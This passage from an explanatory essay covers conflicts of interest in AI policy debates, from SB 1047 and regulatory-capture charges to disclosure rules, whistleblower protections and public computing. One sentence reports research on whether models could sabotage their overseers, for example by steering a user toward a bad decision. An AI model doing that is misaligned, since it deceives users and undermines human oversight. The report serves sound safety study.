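The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It aimed to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

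In a *Fortune* commentary, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She said its "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would not build on software that someone might delete. She expected universities to suffer most, since their students learn from openly released models. She also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and that its cost threshold was arbitrary.

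Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that some of Li's criticisms did not match what the bill required, and that she offered too little as an alternative. Her claim about the kill switch was the weakest, because amendments in June had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control. A student who had downloaded a model would have kept it. Li also conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, and that universities would be affected only if public investment grew enormously. Her point about liability was better, because a company that releases a model's weights cannot control what others do with them, and it might have kept its largest models private to avoid a lawsuit.

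Li had also founded World Labs, a company building AI that understands three-dimensional space. By July 2024, the press had reported that investors valued it at more than $1 billion. One investor was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later called SB 1047 the worst AI bill in the country, according to Fortune (2024). Li's article defended "little tech", a term the firm had used a month earlier as the title of its political agenda.

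The article's author line described Li only as a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI". CalChamber, a business lobby, promoted the article in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* and introduced her by her Stanford posts. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited Li as California's top AI academic when she came out against the bill. Lovely pointed out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who relied on the article had mentioned Li's company or its backers.

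Readers should have had that information, but it does not show that the investment caused her opinion. Li had campaigned for public investment in academic computing for years before she founded World Labs. Hinton also invested in the company, but he supported the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked Li and two other experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on governing the most capable models. In the final version, published in June 2025, they recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders test their models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that lawmakers consider dangers not yet observed. Those recommendations would be surprising if Li were simply serving her investors, but three people led the work and her share in the conclusions is unclear.

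### The regulatory capture accusation

Supporters of SB 1047 met the same kind of suspicion. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped write the bill, also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. His centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to effective altruism (EA), a movement that has spent heavily on reducing existential risk. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of such supporters as "EA just doing EA things". Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in AI company shares after critics called them a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten.

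| Person | Position on SB 1047 | Interest a critic could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Against | Founded World Labs, which had investment from Andreessen Horowitz |
| Yann LeCun | Against | Worked for Meta, which released its models openly |
| Andrew Ng | Against | Ran a fund that starts and invests in AI companies |
| Geoffrey Hinton | For | Formerly at Google; invested in World Labs |
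| Dan Hendrycks | For | Advised xAI; held AI company shares until he gave them away |
| Elon Musk | For | Owned xAI |

A broader accusation is that leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, talk about extinction to obtain rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This would be *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to control.

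In October 2023, Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Hinton answered that his own departure from Google did not fit this theory, because he had left to speak freely about the threat. His 2025 account weakens that reply, though he was still warning of extinction after he stopped receiving a Google salary.

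In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The next month, *The New York Times* reported that Sacks, a venture capitalist, still had stakes in hundreds of companies linked to AI. His spokesperson denied any conflict of interest.

The labs' lobbying only partly fits the accusation that they use fear of AI to obtain strict licensing. Altman proposed a licensing system for powerful models in 2023, which might well have favoured companies like his. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 the following year. Amodei told Newsom that some framework of this kind was critical, whether or not it was this bill, but Anthropic worried about broad enforcement and heavy reporting duties, according to Fortune (2024). By 2025, OpenAI's leaders were arguing against strict licensing. Altman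 told senators that requiring official approval before a model's release would be disastrous, and OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53, the transparency law that followed SB 1047 in California. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which counts against the idea that Anthropic backed it to crush start-ups. It also does not ban open-source models. However, Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so it would have to change little to comply. It has also lobbied for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which it justifies on security grounds but which would also hold back some of its competitors.

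By 2026 the companies were also funding opposing political groups. Anthropic gave $20 million that February to a group supporting candidates who favour AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz were funding a group that opposed many state AI rules. The frontier labs do not share a strategy that a single motive could explain.

LeCun has given two explanations for the warnings. In May 2026 he told Axios that the chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and that Amodei was "completely deluded". The October remarks fit poorly with the commercial motive he described to Axios, because a deluded person is sincere and bad marketing is a poor way to sell a product.

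People who give up company jobs also face suspicion about their motives. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who now works full-time at a French public research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that young employees who resign over extinction fears know they will attract attention. He said they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. Jordan regards superintelligence as science fiction, much as LeCun does, but unlike LeCun he doesn't run an AI company. He once held a part-time research role at Amazon.

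A critic can find a motive for nearly everyone on either side of this debate, so motives cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, but they are a reason to check claims more carefully. Anyone could compare Li's account of the kill switch with the text of the bill, regardless of who had invested in her company. LeCun's view of language models can also be checked. He told Axios in May 2026 that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". By October, he was saying that current AI only reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, according to a report by Park (2026) for the South Korean outlet iNews24.

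### Professors in lab safety posts

Some academics join frontier labs because they are worried about AI. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its safety and security committee. It can delay a model's release until OpenAI addresses its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept Kolter off the board of the for-profit company but let him attend its meetings. He therefore has power that outside critics lack, and some distance from the directors responsible for profit. But the committee deliberates in private, so the public cannot easily tell how strict it is. Kolter also cofounded Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI systems.

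Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, where he devised a way to watermark a chatbot's writing. A language model usually has several plausible next words, and his method used a secret key to choose among them. Readers would not notice the resulting pattern, but anyone with the key could detect it. Aaronson was free to describe the idea in public but could not make the company use it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a working tool for about a year without releasing it. The company had found that nearly a third of ChatGPT users might use the product less if it watermarked their text and a rival's did not. OpenAI also worried about the effect on people who write in a second language.

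Two Toronto professors took research posts at Anthropic. Roger Grosse led a 2023 study there that traced a language model's answers to the training examples that most influenced them. Such work needs access to a large model and its training data, which few universities have. David Duvenaud led a team that tested whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them, for example by steering a user towards a bad decision.

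Critics of these posts say that a respected professor makes a company look more careful than it is. They also argue that labs can choose advisers who accept that the company should keep building. Hinton's remarks about self-censorship apply to safety staff as much as to anyone else. Defenders answer that someone has to do safety work at the companies that have the models, and that if worried researchers stay away, less worried ones will do it.

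Duvenaud's later work suggests that working in a lab does not necessarily make a researcher complacent. In January 2025, after he had returned to Toronto, he and several co-authors published "Gradual Disempowerment". They argued that people could gradually lose control of their economy, culture and governments as AI replaces them, even if no system ever rebels and every company's safety tests succeed.

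## Disclosure, protected speech and public computing power as remedies

The author line of Fei-Fei Li's 2024 article against SB 1047 did not mention her company, so readers could not take it into account. Disclosure rules address this by requiring experts to state the interests that could affect their research or advice. These rules don't help a researcher whose employer blocks a paper, or one who needs a company's computers to do the work. Some reformers therefore want legal protection for employees who speak out, and some want computing power that companies do not control.

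### What witnesses have to declare

The US House of Representatives has a disclosure rule called "Truth in Testimony" for witnesses who do not appear on behalf of a government. The current text, printed in the House Committee on Rules' *Rules Adopted by the Committees of the House of Representatives* (2025), requires them to submit a CV with their written testimony. They must also list any hearing-related federal grants, federal contracts or payments from foreign governments that they or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months, and say whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act for another's benefit, and the rule gives directors, officers and advisers as examples.

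The rule does not generally require witnesses to declare company pay, shares or research funding, a gap that its history helps to explain. According to The New Republic (2021), the House adopted the rule in 1997 in a conservative-led effort to identify witnesses who depended on federal money. The House added foreign money in 2015 and the question about fiduciaries in 2021. As a result, a computer scientist testifying about AI must declare a related grant from the National Science Foundation but may not have to declare a salary from Google.

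Other legislatures ask witnesses to disclose less. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes how witnesses file written testimony in advance but mentions no declaration of interests, and The New Republic reported in 2021 that the Senate had no rule requiring one. In Britain, the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) asks witnesses how they would like their name and job title to appear and warns them that misleading a committee is a serious offence, but it does not ask about their interests.

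According to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament, witnesses to House of Lords committees do not have to declare money from countries that the government regards as a threat, and there were no plans to change this. Individual committees can still ask witnesses to declare interests. In the 2006–07 session, for example, the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology asked everyone who gave evidence to one inquiry to declare relevant professional interests and memberships.

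Suppose two professors testify about a bill to regulate AI. One works a day a week as a salaried researcher at a frontier lab, and the other sits on that lab's board.

| Where they testify | Part-time salary | Board seat |
|---|---|---|
| US House, general rule | Not clearly covered, though a full CV would show it | Must declare |
| House Armed Services Committee, under its 2021 form | Must declare | Must declare |
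| US Senate | No general duty | No general duty |
| UK House of Commons | Only if the committee asks | Only if the committee asks |

The general House rule can therefore miss the most familiar kind of joint post. The Armed Services Committee's form was better because, as The New Republic reported, it also covered payments from private organisations with a material interest in the hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists questions that other committees have added, but these concern lawsuits against the federal government and pending deals with foreign governments.

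Even the existing duties depend on witnesses' own judgement, so the most careful witnesses disclose the most. The New Republic looked at 70 witnesses from the first eight months of 2021 who were affiliated with think tanks that had received foreign funding. Only 14 said they represented their think tank, and 29 disclosed any relevant funding it had received. Several think tanks did not regard their fellows as fiduciaries. By contrast, the Stanford economist Michael Boskin declared his seat on Oracle's board at a hearing about pandemic relief, though it had little relevance, because he preferred to err on the side of caution.

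It also covers only formal testimony. As the founder of an AI company, Li would probably have had to declare her role to a House committee, but no such rule applied to her magazine article, and none applies to an expert's private conversation with a legislator.

### Disclosure in scientific journals

Leading journals ask authors to disclose much more than Congress asks of witnesses, but many authors seem not to comply. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for each author's links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, and counted those within the period the journal's policy covered, which ranged from three to five years.

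By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. Only 20% showed a tie anywhere in the paper, including in the list of authors' employers. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

The broad definition of a tie includes employment and funding, but the most common kind was past collaboration, such as writing a paper with a company's employee. A social scientist who had worked with someone at Microsoft three years earlier might honestly not consider that a competing interest in a study of Facebook. Company and university researchers publish together so often in AI that the same definition would probably cover a large part of the field.

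However, the search missed many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which those editors had received company funding. About a third of the editors had a recent tie of their own, and none of the published papers mentioned these ties.

The study estimates that about 80% of the articles had an industry tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, but this figure is much less certain than the others. Most reviewers are anonymous, so the estimate assumes that they have ties at the same rate as the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30%. Reviewers who choose to be named may differ from those who do not. A tie also does not show that a reviewer treated a paper differently.

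Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A company might well prefer the first subject because it directs attention to users' choices and away from its product. But companies may simply have funded people who already studied misinformation. The study did not cover research on AI risk, so its percentages do not apply there.

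### The philosophers' letter

One of the study's co-authors, Cailin O'Connor, also helped start a campaign for disclosure in philosophy, where AI companies now pay for fellowships, research centres and consulting. In July 2026, O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to declare industry ties. They reported in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* that the letter had about 170 signatures. They argued that a company can distort a field without corrupting anyone, by paying for honest work on the questions that suit it.

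Victor Kumar's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts the case for disclosure in philosophy. Readers can check a philosophical argument's logic for themselves, so it needs somewhat less protection than an experiment, but they cannot see which questions the author chose to ignore or which objections the author dismissed too quickly. Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, nevertheless thinks company money is a minor influence on a field that already leans heavily against AI because journals and grant-makers reward people for finding ethical problems. He also fears that signatories who really believe AI companies resemble tobacco companies will not be satisfied with a disclosure note and may try to keep industry-funded work out of journals.

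Callender replied that the letter asked for "transparency, not disassociation", though he thinks disassociation is right in some cases, such as tobacco and public health. He also pointed out that tobacco-funded research did great damage even though it was a minority of the work on smoking. That answers Kumar's claim that a few funded enthusiasts cannot do much harm, but not his point about other incentives. If a foundation grant can steer research as much as a Google grant, it makes sense to disclose both. Kumar disclosed his own funders, including the John Templeton Foundation.

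Commenting on O'Connor and Callender's post, the philosopher Patrick Lin worried that disclosure would burden academics, who may not know who paid for every conference trip. Another commenter proposed a personal register of interests that papers could refer to. A register would suit joint posts especially well because it could show when someone started and left a company role.

### Expert panels and the case for separation

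In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The limit on affiliations stops one company or university from dominating the panel, but many members could still have separate ties to the same funder.

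In September 2026, a dispute arose over panel members' links to donors. Donations are harder to judge than salaries because the money often goes to an institute rather than to its director. The director may earn the same whatever the institute concludes, but may know that the institute cannot survive without the donor. A disclosure form that covers only personal income would miss this dependence.

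Disclosure also leaves the conflict of interest in place, and it can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A professor with a reputation to protect may behave better than a student in a laboratory, but the result shows that disclosure does not automatically cancel out bias.

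*Sequestration* goes further by ending or sharply limiting ties between researchers and an industry. The Abdallas favour this remedy in the Grey Hoodie Project. It would deal with the self-censorship Hinton described. Several universities took this approach to tobacco when they stopped accepting the industry's money.

A strict ban would do much more harm in AI than in tobacco research. A medical school can study lung cancer without help from a cigarette company, but academics can hardly study the most capable AI models without dealing with the companies that own them. A ban might also push people with joint posts to leave their universities and publish less. A narrower version seems more practical. For example, governments could keep people whom companies currently pay off the panels that draft rules, but still invite them to testify as industry witnesses. Callender described another intermediate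 option from the University of California, where an offer of tobacco money triggers a special review.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Neither disclosure nor sequestration helps the public learn what company researchers know but cannot say. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, declined to sign even though he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

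On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Hinton was among the scientists who endorsed it. The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. It made four requests of AI companies:

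- They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
- They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They should let employees discuss risks in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

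The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. An employee might be wrong about the danger or reveal details that help a competitor or a criminal. But a company that can keep requiring internal reviews can delay a warning indefinitely.

### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets part of the second request. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees may also report violations of SB 53. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

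The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Of the two professors in the earlier example, the one with a part-time salary would qualify only if the job involved such work, and the board member would not qualify because they are not an employee. The protection does not extend to reports made to journalists or outside safety groups, and working with such groups was at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

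Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. Companies could not make them sign these rights away.

The European Union's whistleblower directive already covers a wider range of people, including contractors, shareholders, former staff and non-executive board members, so both professors could use it. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People may report directly to an authority, but they can usually go public only if earlier reports failed or the danger is imminent. Unlike the American bill, the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, not warnings about dangerous conduct that is still legal.

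In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers signed an open letter, compared with the 13 who had signed "Right to Warn" two years before. A company would find it much harder to punish so many people than one, and the signers can state a shared opinion without revealing anything confidential. An individual who wants to publish a worrying test result unknown to outsiders is still in a weak position, because the protected course in California is to take it to officials or managers. No law can make people speak if they keep quiet out of loyalty or because they no longer see a problem.

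### Public computing power

If publicly funded computers let universities offer the company-scale resources in Yue's model, researchers would have less reason to take a company post or choose topics that a company likes.

The main American effort to provide public computing power is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics access to computers, data and models. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024. In 2025 it invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years.

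California is still planning its public computing cluster, CalCompute. SB 53 set up a group to design it, with a report due by January 1, 2027, but made the plan depend on the legislature funding it. Britain's AI Research Resource already includes Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine called Dawn in Cambridge. The British government has promised to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

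Frontier labs have access to far more computing power. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. The full million would be more than 180 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI, which researchers across Britain share. The chips differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to computing power, but even a twentyfold expansion would leave a large gap.

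Academics can do useful work with less computing power than a frontier lab has. A few hundred chips are enough to study how smaller models learn, or to test whether a safety method works on a model that anyone can download. Public computers help most with this kind of research and least with questions about the newest and most capable systems, which are often the questions governments want answered.

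Companies also provide some of the public computing power. When the NAIRR pilot began, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic offered ten researchers access to its Claude model for work on climate change. These gifts made the pilot larger, and OpenAI's credits supported research that might embarrass the company. But the donors could choose the subjects and decline to renew their support, so a researcher who avoids a joint post may still rely on a company's goodwill.

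Money alone would not solve academics' lack of access to models. Most academics can use a frontier lab's model only by sending it questions and reading the answers. They cannot inspect its weights or training data, which Roger Grosse's team could do at Anthropic. The company may also change or withdraw the model before anyone can check a result.

An AI company can close a critic's account. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. They argued that companies' terms of use, written to stop misuse, also discouraged independent testing. Such a promise would cost far less than a supercomputer, but researchers would depend on the companies to keep it unless the law required them to.
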